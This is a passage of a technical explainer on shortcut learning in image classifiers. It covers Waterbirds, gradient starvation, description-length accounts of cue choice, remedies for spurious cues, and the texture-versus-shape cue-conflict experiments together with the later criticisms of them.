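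In more natural images, one cue rarely displaces another so completely. A network that used only the background would misclassify nearly all the water birds on land, but Sagawa and colleagues' fully trained network correctly classified 60.0 per cent of the group it did worst on. When they stopped training early, that figure was 6.7 per cent, although average accuracy was already 93.8 per cent. This would be expected if the network learned the background first and the bird later. The background may not be the only reason for the low figure, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) points out that the large majority of land birds in this dataset is also a shortcut.

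### Ease of extraction against predictivity

For cues such as colour or outline, where counting thresholds doesn't work, one can measure how easily each cue can be read from a network's layers before training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) drew ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, passed the images through untrained CNNs, and trained a linear classifier to read each property from the upper layers. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture.

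They then trained CNNs on images in which two of these cues both predicted the label perfectly. In the trained networks, colour was easier to read than shape, and shape easier than texture, the same order as before training. Sometimes the cue that was harder to read became even harder to read than it had been in the untrained network. The order holds for these drawings but may differ in photographs, where texture is often discussed as a possible shortcut.

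A cue that a linear classifier can read from a layer does not necessarily decide the network's answer. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen directly tested which cue the network used. Each input had 32 bits, with an easy linear cue in one half and a harder, parity-type cue in the other. The harder cue matched the label 90 per cent of the time. The network used it when the easy cue was barely better than chance, but the easy cue already had more influence when it matched the label only 80 per cent of the time.

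*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varied predictivity and availability separately. Each example in its artificial data has two hidden values, and the sign of each agrees with the label at a chosen rate. Each value is multiplied by a scale factor and spread over 100 input numbers in a random direction. A larger factor makes the cue more prominent in the input but no more reliable. Because it can make sense to use two informative cues together, the researchers measured how much more a network relied on the prominent cue than the best possible classifier does.

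When both cues predicted the label correctly 90 per cent of the time, networks relied too heavily on the more prominent one. If the difference in scale was large enough, they did so even when the more prominent cue was correct only 85 per cent of the time. This bias grew with the number of layers. It was larger in networks with ReLU or tanh units than in linear networks, which were relatively unbiased.

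A calculation with the neural tangent kernel gives a similar result for a very wide network with one hidden layer. Let a be a cue's scale and μ the distance of each class's average from zero before scaling. With ReLU units, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product aμ. Predictivities of 90 and 85 per cent correspond to μ = 1.28 and μ = 1.04, so the less reliable cue has the greater influence once its scale is about 24 per cent larger. A linear network has no such bias. The calculation relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The trained networks in the depth experiment were given cues whose scales differed by a factor of 64.

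The space a cue takes up in an image has a similar effect. Hermann and colleagues generated pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. A CNN favoured the larger object, even when that object's colour was the less reliable guide. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason networks use them. In Waterbirds images, the researchers kept the bird 99 per cent predictive of the label and varied the reliability of the background. As the background became more reliable, the network's accuracy on images where the bird and background conflicted fell much further than an ideal classifier's would. Accuracy on these images rose when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

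A cue's availability can depend on how well it predicts the label. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, a cue became more available, by the paper's measure, as its correlation with the true label increased.

### Gradient starvation

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) uses the logistic loss to explain why a network that has learned an easy cue does not go on to learn the harder one as well. Under this loss, an example loses its influence on training once the network classifies it confidently. Suppose the network learns that water in the picture means "water bird", and yg, the output multiplied by the label, rises from 0 to 5 for a typical photograph. The influence of that photograph falls by a factor of about 75, so training on it now does very little to teach the network the bird's outline, which is in the same photograph.

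The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which found that frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues gave it an exact definition. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i, and let zⱼ be the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ / d(sᵢ²) < 0

which means that strengthening one feature weakens the network's final response to the other. They proved that this happens in a linearised network with two classes and two features of unequal strength that overlap in the training examples. Their experiments suggest that the effect also occurs outside these conditions. In one of them, a network had to separate two crescents of points and learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly, so that a straight line could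 just separate them, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual forms of regularisation did not bring the curve back.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a book of chess games in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can predict every move in the book by following the arrows, and nothing in its training then pushes it to learn chess, although the book contains the necessary information. In a similar effect that psychologists call blocking, animals that have learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fail to learn a second signal that is just as reliable.

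Starvation can also help if new inputs contain the same easy cue, because a network that learns only that cue is less likely to overfit. Starvation is incomplete as long as the easy cue predicts some labels wrongly. The 56 images of water birds on land keep a strong influence on training because their background predicts the wrong label. But the network can fit these few images by memorising them, and Sagawa and colleagues' results suggest that it partly did, since it classified all of its worst group correctly in training but only 60.0 per cent in testing.

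### The choice of cue as a cost in bits

Whether a network memorises exceptions or learns a better rule should depend on how many exceptions there are. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this into a prediction. As when Goldblum and colleagues compressed the CIFAR-10 labels, the total cost is the length of a rule plus the bits needed wherever the rule is wrong or uncertain. The proposal is that a trained network behaves as if it chose the rule p with the smallest value of

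L(p) + N × (excess bits per example)

L(p) is the description length of the rule and N is the number of training examples. The excess is the average number of bits needed per label beyond what the best predictor would need. For example, Shah and colleagues' unreliable coordinate left both labels equally likely for a tenth of the examples. Each of those labels takes one bit to encode, so the excess is 0.1 bits per example.

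Suppose that a background rule for water birds takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess of 0.1 bits per example. A rule based on the bird's shape takes 1,100 bits and has an excess of 0.01. A third rule also uses every cue that is specific to one environment, such as marks on a camera lens that identify the lake where the photographer worked, and the mix of birds at that lake. It takes 21,100 bits and has no excess. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements. They give the following totals in bits, with the lowest in bold:

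| Training examples | Background rule | Shape rule | Rule with every environment-specific cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **200** | 1,110 | 21,100 |
| 100,000 | 10,100 | **2,100** | 21,100 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 101,100 | **21,100** |

The shape rule gives a shorter total description than the background rule when 0.09N exceeds 1,000, at about 11,000 examples. It gives the shortest description until 0.01N exceeds 20,000, at 2,000,000 examples.

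More data can therefore remove one shortcut and introduce another. The shape rule takes longer to describe than the background rule, but this extra length is counted only once, while the background rule's errors add to the total with every example. In a large enough dataset, the shape rule's rare errors also add more length than describing the lens marks and the lakes would. The resulting rule is the most accurate of the three on photographs from the same lakes, but it may fail at a new lake, which would make it a shortcut too, though a very complex one.

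The calculation also shows when collecting more data is useless. If every water bird in the training photographs were over water, the background rule would have no excess, and no number of examples would bring the shape rule's total bits below the background rule's. Geirhos and colleagues observe that shortcuts rarely disappear just because a dataset grows. More varied photographs help more. If they raised the background rule's excess to 0.2 bits, the shape rule would need fewer total bits from about 5,300 examples instead of 11,000.

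### Testing the prediction with coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested their account on small images of handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether the digit was at least 5. The images came from two artificial environments, one in which red meant "5 or more" and one in which green did.

In one version, three quarters of the images came from the same environment, so colour alone predicted the label 75 per cent of the time. The digit's shape always predicted the label but was harder to learn. In the other version, the environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also reversed 15 per cent of the labels, so shape alone could be right at most 85 per cent of the time. A watermark, a column of black and white pixels at the edge of each image, identified the environment and, combined with the colour, determined the label exactly. To use the watermark,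 a network had to memorise 50 random patterns for each environment.

The researchers estimated L(p) by training networks on data in which only the relevant cue was informative. They added up the extra bits the networks needed to predict new labels before fully learning the rule. By this measure, a rule that a network learns from few examples has a short description. The researchers used these estimates to predict how many training examples it would take for a network to switch from one cue to another. They then trained networks on datasets of many sizes and measured how far accuracy fell when they shuffled each cue between test images.

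In the first version, networks relied on colour when they were trained on few examples and on shape when they were trained on more. In the second, reliance on shape peaked at an intermediate number of examples and then declined as the networks began to use the watermarks. The researchers repeated the experiment with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermark patterns. The correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

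This is strong evidence for these tasks, since the same account predicts both when a network abandons a simple shortcut and when it adopts a complex one. But because it measures simplicity by ease of learning, it cannot explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. The paper also notes that its candidate rules use entirely separate cues and so predict an abrupt switch, whereas real networks combine cues and switch gradually. Estimating description lengths requires training many networks from scratch, so the experiments used only small fully connected networks and simple images. Real cues often overlap and are only partly predictive.

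The account suggests that pretraining, which means training on a large, varied dataset before the task, should let a network switch to the shape rule after fewer examples. If the network has already learned to represent birds, describing the shape rule takes fewer additional bits. Marty and colleagues did not test this prediction.

### Making networks use other cues

One way to counter gradient starvation is to stop the network from becoming so confident in the first cue it learns. Pezeshki and colleagues did this with spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. They tested it on coloured digits whose colour agreed with the label in 80 to 90 per cent of training images but only 10 per cent of test images. Accuracy on the test images was 23.7 per cent with ordinary training and 68.4 per cent with spectral decoupling, compared with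 73.0 per cent for a network trained on grey images. The network still learned the colour, but was less confident about it, so the digit's shape could outweigh it. Pezeshki and colleagues used the test environment to help choose the strength of the penalty, which is not normally possible.

Another approach is to train several networks in the hope that they will use different cues, but different random starting points are not enough. Shah and colleagues trained networks independently on their data and found that all of them used the simplest cue, so combining the networks' answers did not bring in the more complex cues. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered examples, did not help either.

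Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, therefore made the networks' differences part of the training loss. For each training example, they calculated how each classifier's output would change if its inputs changed slightly. If two classifiers respond to the same inputs in the same way, the product of these gradients is large, and the method adds it to the loss:

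total loss = sum of classification losses + λ × sum of gradient products over all pairs

The number λ sets the strength of this penalty. All the classifiers must still fit the labels, but in different ways. If ordinary training finds the simplest rule, a varied collection must include more complex ones.

The method was tested on collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, an item of clothing, a house number and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each of the four predicted the label. In every experiment with ordinary training, all 32 networks used only the digit and did no better than chance when only another image predicted the label. Several common forms of regularisation did not change this. With the new penalty, some networks used patterns that the ordinary ones had ignored. The method also improved recognition of human activities after training on biased photographs, and of objects across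 different visual styles. A later version needed fewer networks.

Someone still has to choose a network from the collection, and ordinary test images cannot show which one follows the intended rule. Teney and colleagues suggest using a small set of examples from a different source, or having an expert inspect what each network responds to. They reported both the average and the best accuracy in each collection. The best accuracy shows that the collection contains a good network, but achieving it in practice requires identifying that network. The method therefore still needs outside information, though at selection rather than during training.

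Sagawa and colleagues supply that information during training by labelling each image with both its bird and its background. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation, reduces the loss in whichever group has the highest loss. With early stopping to limit memorisation, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.0 per cent but lowered average accuracy by about four points. Someone has to identify the unwanted cue beforehand, and protecting against one known shift may not protect against another. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most existing remedies lose worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species within the smallest group changes.

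## The cue-conflict experiments on texture and shape

In Waterbirds, the misleading cue was the background. Networks can also differ from people in which cue they use within the object itself. A cat has a shape, the arrangement of its contours, and its fur has a texture, a surface pattern whose statistics are roughly the same across a region of the image. In almost every photograph of a cat, both indicate the label "cat", so accuracy on ordinary test images cannot show which one a network uses.

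For years, many researchers assumed that CNNs recognise objects by shape. They thought that the first layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and car windows, and the last layers combine the parts into objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) call this the shape hypothesis in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. Some evidence supported this hypothesis. Visualisations of the later layers often highlighted object parts, and Kubilius and colleagues found in 2016 that CNNs recognised about 40 per cent of object silhouettes. CNNs were also the best available models of activity in the brain areas that people use to recognise objects.

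### Teapots, glass animals and small patches

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled the silhouettes of 40 objects with the surfaces of other things, giving a teapot, for example, the dimples of a golf ball. People readily named the objects by their shape. VGG-19, a 19-layer CNN trained on ImageNet, gave the shape's label as its first choice for only 5 of the 40 images and the texture's label for only 4, so most of its answers matched neither. It labeled an airplane covered in otter fur as a hatchet, a nail or a hook. The network rated the shape's label as more probable than the texture's for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals.

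The researchers then tested two CNNs on objects without their usual textures. Neither network ranked the correct label first for any of 20 glass figurines or 40 outline drawings. VGG-19's first choice for a glass goose was "web site". For 14 of the outlines, its first or second choice was "envelope", probably because the training photographs included white envelopes with thin black lines.

These failures might only mean that glass animals and line drawings are unlike anything in the training data. The last experiment is harder to explain that way, because it used silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. Scrambling the parts of each silhouette destroyed its global shape (the form of the whole) but kept much of the local shape. Human accuracy fell to 28 per cent, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers kept the global shape and altered the contour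 locally, people had no difficulty and the networks failed. Baker and colleagues concluded that CNNs use some local shape but have no access to global shape. A later paper, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarises the first experiment as showing that networks classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, which is a stronger claim than 4 matches out of 40 can support.

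A network may need only local information to classify images. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built CNNs called BagNets that cannot use global shape. They replaced many of the 3 × 3 filters in ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN, with 1 × 1 filters, so each unit in the top layer receives information from a patch at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, depending on the version. The network calculates how strongly each patch indicates each of the 1,000 classes, then averages over all patches, so the arrangement of the patches doesn't affect the answer.

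A patch of 33 × 33 pixels covers about 2 per cent of the image. With patches of this size, BagNet had the correct label among its five best guesses for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet test images, compared with 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5 per cent, similar to AlexNet's, the CNN that made deep learning popular in 2012. Some of the patches that contributed most were outside the object. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to be photographed holding their catch.

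BagNets classify ImageNet photographs well without using global shape, but ordinary CNNs might still use it, so Brendel and Bethge looked for similarities between the two. They scrambled photographs into texture-like images that keep local patterns but not the overall form, and the accuracy of VGG-16, a relative of VGG-19, fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent. The scrambling method does not work for ResNets. In another test, they covered several separate parts of an image, one at a time and then all together. If the parts are far enough apart, covering them all changes a BagNet's output by the sum of the individual changes. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but less so of deeper and more accurate networks, which suggests that those networks combine information over larger distances.

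### How the cue-conflict test works

Geirhos and colleagues compared people and networks on the same images, using 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle, truck and elephant. Across nine experiments, 97 people made 48,560 judgements. Both people and CNNs recognised nearly all of the ordinary photographs and close-ups of textures. CNNs did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on edge drawings. As with the glass figurines, the CNNs may have done worse because these kinds of image were unfamiliar, so the researchers also needed images that combined shapes with realistic textures.

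They made these by style transfer, a technique that uses a trained CNN to combine two pictures. It adjusts the pixels of a new image until the CNN's responses to it match the layout of its responses to the first picture and the overall statistics of its responses to the second. Combining a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin gives a cat with grey, wrinkled skin. The researchers produced five images for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape and texture category, or 1,280 in total. Shape and texture belong to the same category in 80 of these and conflict in the other 1,200. The researchers used only source pictures that all four CNNs in the study had classified correctly.

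Each trial with people followed the same steps:

1. A square appeared for 300 milliseconds to show where to look.
2. The image appeared for 200 milliseconds.
3. A pattern of noise replaced it for another 200 milliseconds. This limited further processing in the brain, to make the comparison with CNNs fairer, since these pass information only forwards.
4. The participant had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons.

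The instructions did not mention shape or texture and told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks had been trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the researchers mapped their outputs to the same 16. The shape score, usually called "shape bias", is

shape score = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape is the number of answers that match the shape and N_texture the number that match the texture. For a cat with elephant skin, "cat" counts towards the first, "elephant" counts towards the second, and the score ignores "dog".

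People scored 95.9 per cent, AlexNet 42.9, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2. The human figure comes from only ten of the 97 participants, but each of them judged all 1,280 images, and the gap between people and networks is far larger than the differences between individual participants.

The score measures which cue a network prefers, not how well it recognises either one. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues repeated the test with a ResNet-50 in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024). About 15 per cent of the network's answers matched the shape, 52 per cent the texture and 33 per cent neither. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) questions the test, partly because some of the "textures" also contain shapes, such as rows of bottles.

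When Geirhos and colleagues told ten other people to ignore the texture, the results hardly changed. Ten more people had to ignore the shape and name the texture, and they still chose the shape in about 70 per cent of the answers that counted. A ResNet trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection, had a texture bias similar to that of one trained on ImageNet. The researchers also cut silhouettes out of texture pictures, much as Baker and colleagues had done. People again favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker, so the size of the gap between people and networks depends partly on how researchers create the conflict.

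### Retraining on Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues suggested, based on the BagNet results, that if local patterns are enough to classify ImageNet photographs, training does little to make a network learn global shape. This is the same idea as gradient starvation.

To test the explanation, the researchers made texture useless for recognizing objects. They redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. A lemur might have the brushstrokes of a seascape, but its outline mostly remains. They used a different style-transfer method from the one that produced the test images, so that a network could not do well on the test merely because it had been trained on images made the same way.

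The next table gives the percentage of test images for which a network's five best guesses included the correct label. Each network was tested on the same kind of images it was trained on.

| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

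BagNets, which classify images from small patches, lost far more accuracy on the stylised images than the ResNet-50 did, so small patches are much less informative in those images. Training on stylised images raised the ResNet-50's shape score on the cue-conflict test from 22 to 81 per cent. The network had already been trained on ordinary ImageNet, so it had learned to use texture and then largely stopped relying on it. What it learned also carried over to ordinary photographs, on which it reached 82.6 per cent accuracy. A network trained only on ordinary photographs reached 16.4 per cent on stylised ones.

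Since the architecture stayed the same, the change in score must come from the training images. A deep CNN can therefore classify by shape even though its convolutional filters are small. The experiment is weaker evidence about which cue the architecture favours when both are useful, because texture carries almost no information about the label in Stylized-ImageNet. On ordinary photographs, the networks could have used either cue and mostly used texture. Texture may predict ImageNet's labels better, for instance because the dataset includes many dog breeds with similar outlines. It may also be easier for a CNN to extract.

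Networks trained on stylised images were more accurate under most kinds of distortion, such as added noise or low contrast, and Geirhos and colleagues attributed this to their use of shape. But a high shape score is not enough to make a network robust. On a standard set of 15 image corruptions, the network trained only on stylised images had a slightly higher error score (77.3) than the network trained on ordinary images (76.7). Training on both kinds of image together lowered the score to 69.3.

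### Augmentation, objective and architecture

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether texture is easier than shape for CNNs to learn. They used figures in which a large letter consists of many small copies of another letter, such as an H made of S's. The large letter represents shape and the small ones represent texture. Naming the large letter and naming the small ones involve the same alphabet, so a perfect classifier could do equally well on either task. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples to do so. This is consistent with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that shape was easier than texture to read from untrained CNNs. Letters are much simpler than animals, but the result is evidence that texture is not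 always easier for CNNs to learn.

The researchers then looked for causes in how engineers train networks on ImageNet. One is random cropping, which cuts out part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of its area, and enlarges it. A small crop of a cat may show plenty of fur but no complete outline. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 on only the centre of each photograph instead, its shape score rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. The scores of three other CNNs also rose.

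Other kinds of augmentation make texture a less reliable cue to an image's category. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it. The last column gives accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet categories.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape score | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
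| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + more frequent alterations | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Training on photographs with ordinary alterations, and no paintings, led the network to prefer shape. The share of all its answers that matched the shape rose from 11.7 to 38.3 per cent, so worse recognition of texture does not fully explain its higher shape score. But it lost 5.5 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Most of the improvement on sketches came from distorting the colours, and sketch accuracy hardly changed as the shape score rose from 30.7 to 62.2 per cent.

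The training objective mattered less than augmentation. A ResNet-50 trained on labels scored 21.9 per cent, while one trained to detect how far a photograph had been rotated scored 32.3 per cent. Another objective that does not use labels lowered the score to 14.4 per cent. SimCLR, a method that trains a network to respond similarly to altered copies of the same photograph, gave 37.0 per cent. But a network trained on labels with the same alterations scored 40.4 per cent, so SimCLR's high score was probably due to its augmentation.

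Changes of architecture also had modest effects. Among 16 accurate ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones tended to have higher shape scores. A network designed to resemble the primate visual system scored only 20.3 per cent. A ResNet-50 scored 23.2 per cent, and 20.2 per cent when attention replaced every convolution. However, this version of attention combined information only from nearby positions, as convolution does.

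Hermann and colleagues also found that networks whose answers follow texture still contain information about shape. They froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained linear classifiers to identify the shape or texture category of a conflict image from the internal layers, where chance accuracy was 6.25 per cent. From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified shape with 77.9 per cent accuracy and texture with 65.6 per cent. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2 and 80.9 per cent. Accuracy for shape fell in the layers after that, so these networks lose some of the shape information just before they produce an answer. These results weaken the claim that CNNs have no access to shape, although style transfer preserves both local and global shape, and the classifiers could have used either.

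### Scores of later models

Vision transformers have higher shape scores than most CNNs. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) first reported this for a few networks. It also found that ResNet's errors were distributed more like people's when all the wrong answers that the shape score ignores were counted. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) confirmed the higher scores in a comparison of 52 models. It also found that shape scores rose steadily with the strength of adversarial training, and that networks trained this way had some of the highest scores. However, these networks became more vulnerable to other distortions, and rotating the images by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

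Gavrikov and colleagues tested many kinds of model on the same conflict images in 2024. The last four rows of the table show multimodal models, which combine an image network with a language model. These models had to choose from a list of the 16 categories.

| Model | Shape score | Answers matching either cue |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 22.3% | 67.3% |
| ViT, first trained on a larger version of ImageNet | 45.4% | 63.7% |
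| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 71.8% |
| CLIP with a large ViT | 59.8% | 83.8% |
| CLIP with a large ViT, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 32.1% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4V (OpenAI) | 47.9% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision (Google) | 64.1% | 82.3% |
| InternVL Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 89.3% |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 72.3% |

CLIP with a ResNet-50 scored no higher than an ordinary ResNet-50, so training on images with text does not raise the score by itself. The high score also required a ViT. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet labels nearly halved the score without changing the architecture, the opposite of the effect in the Stylized-ImageNet experiment. Both experiments indicate that something about the ImageNet task encourages networks to use texture.

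Scale has a less consistent effect. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) reported that their model, then the largest ViT of its kind, matched human shape preference more closely than earlier models did. But among the CLIP-like models that Gavrikov and colleagues tested, one with about 8 billion weights scored lower than one with 5 billion. In the multimodal models, a larger language model did not reliably raise the score either.

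The 19 multimodal models that followed the multiple-choice instructions averaged 61.6 per cent, close to the score of the CLIP network that many of them use to process images. Individual models scored between 9.5 points below and 7.4 points above their own image networks. Rewording the question could move one model's score between 49 and 72 per cent, with little effect on how often it recognised either cue. The researchers searched for the best wordings using the test images themselves, so the range might be smaller on other images. These models date from 2023 or early 2024, and much more capable ones have since replaced them, so their scores are not a guide to the multimodal models of late 2026.

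The highest shape-bias scores come from generative classifiers, which are text-to-image models that researchers use to classify a picture by checking which label, used as a description, best accounts for it. According to *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), Google's Imagen scored 99 per cent, Stable Diffusion 93 and Google's Parti 92. Individual people ranged from 92 to 99 per cent. Imagen and Stable Diffusion learn by removing noise from images, and noise hides fine texture before it hides outlines. When the researchers trained and tested a ResNet-50 on images with the same kind of noise, its score rose from 21 to 78 per cent. Noise probably doesn't explain the high scores entirely, because Parti builds images piece by piece without removing noise.

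Changing only the test images can also raise a model's score. Gavrikov and colleagues added noise to the conflict images and raised one multimodal model's score from 59.2 to as much as 89.5 per cent. Shuffling small patches of the images lowered the score to 8.4 per cent. The noise made texture harder to recognise, so the higher score does not show that the model became better at recognising shape in general.

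More recent work continues to manipulate fine detail and the training objective. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) changes the training images over time to imitate human visual development. It mostly reports the median score across categories, so its figures are not directly comparable with overall averages. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) finds that removing fine detail from images makes models behave more like people on a set of tests that includes the cue-conflict test. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that models come closest to people when their training combines a generative objective with ordinary classification.

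## Whether networks really are biased towards texture

A ResNet-50 that labels an image of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant may still use outlines in ordinary photographs, where shape and texture agree. Since the cue-conflict experiments, researchers have tested similar networks in other ways and reached opposite conclusions about texture bias, partly because they measured different things.

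### Preference, reliance and sensitivity

A network's cue preference is the cue that decides its answer when two cues point to different labels. Its cue reliance is how much its accuracy on ordinary images falls when researchers remove a cue. Its cue sensitivity is how well it identifies the label from one cue alone.

Suppose a network can recognise every cat from its outline alone and also from its fur alone. It is highly sensitive to both cues but relies on neither, because either is enough. It still has to give a single answer for the cat with elephant skin. If it always classifies such images by texture, its shape score is zero, the same as that of a network that recognises textures but no outlines.

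Another weakness of the score is that it ignores how often a network names neither the shape nor the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues illustrate this in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* with two imaginary networks. One names the shape in 8 per cent of the conflict images and the texture in 2 per cent. The other names the shape in 80 per cent and the texture in 20 per cent. Both have a shape score of 80 per cent, although the first names neither in 90 per cent of the images. A score can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures. As Kim and colleagues gradually reduced the precision of the numbers stored in several ResNets, which damages a network, the shape scores rose while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell.

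### Problems with the conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the original conflict test:

1. The textures are impure. They carry colour and pieces of outline, so a boat with the texture of chairs contains recognisable parts of chairs.
2. The texture covers the background as well as the object. A CNN adds up evidence from all positions, and the texture supplies evidence in more of them than the shape does.
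3. Participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

A study by Kim and colleagues supports the concern about the textures. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the conflict images. On average, people named 78 per cent of the shapes correctly but only 42 per cent of the textures. Agreement between participants, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures. In the original experiments, people had recognised nearly all the close-ups that supplied the textures, so the style transfer probably made them hard to identify. People's shape score of 96 per cent may therefore be so high partly because they could not name some of the textures.

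The scoring of the networks is also questionable, because it uses only 16 categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test counts the answer as "cat", since rabbits are not among the 16. When Kim and colleagues allowed all 1,000 ImageNet labels, CNNs named the shape in 4 per cent of the images and the texture in 21 per cent. Restricting the labels to the 16 categories raised these figures to 20 and 30 per cent.

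Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, had already tested the objection about the background. They adapted a test that psychologists use with children. An experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object, calls it a "dax", and asks which of two other objects is also a dax, one with the same shape or one with the same texture. Children show a shape bias in this test from about the age of two. The researchers fed a network images of the three objects separately and compared its internal responses just before the output layer. They counted the image whose response was more similar to that of the first as the network's choice. This method needs no category labels, so it also works for unfamiliar objects and untrained networks, and no trials are discarded.

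On the original conflict images, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels chose the shape in 2 per cent of trials. Tartaglini and colleagues then faded only the background texture to white in steps. Every network chose the shape more often as the background faded. With a white background, the ResNet-50 chose it slightly more than half the time. Vision transformers reached 70 to 80 per cent, as did a CNN trained on video from a camera on one child's head. A ResNet-50 trained without labels, by a method called DINO, reached nearly 100 per cent.

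An untrained ResNet-50 also chose the shape most of the time, which suggests a simpler explanation. The matching shapes covered exactly the same pixels, and this overlap could have made the responses similar. But when the researchers varied the objects' size and randomized their position, every network still chose the shape more often than chance.

The preference for shape was weaker with 16 simple, unfamiliar shapes filled with 16 textures, and some networks preferred texture when the shapes were large. When the shapes were in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 stayed close to choosing shape 50 per cent of the time, and several trained networks chose shape more often than their untrained counterparts did. Training on ordinary photographs had therefore taught these trained networks something about shape that carried over to new objects.

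The background texture explains much of the networks' low shape scores, but not the difference from people, who chose the shape even with the background in place. The kind of object image also matters. When Baker and colleagues filled plain silhouettes with texture on a clean background, VGG-19 seldom recognised the shape. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that a filled silhouette loses the object's inner features, such as a cat's eyes, while whitening the background preserves them.

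### Removing one cue at a time

To measure reliance on colour, texture and shape, Burgert and colleagues altered 50 ordinary photographs from each of 16 everyday categories. They removed colour by converting the images to grey. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths out textures such as fur but keeps strong edges. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well.

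Twenty people saw each photograph in only one version, for 200 milliseconds, and chose from a list of written category names instead of icons. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and networks kept. ConvNeXtV2 and EfficientNet are newer CNN designs than ResNet-50.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
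| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
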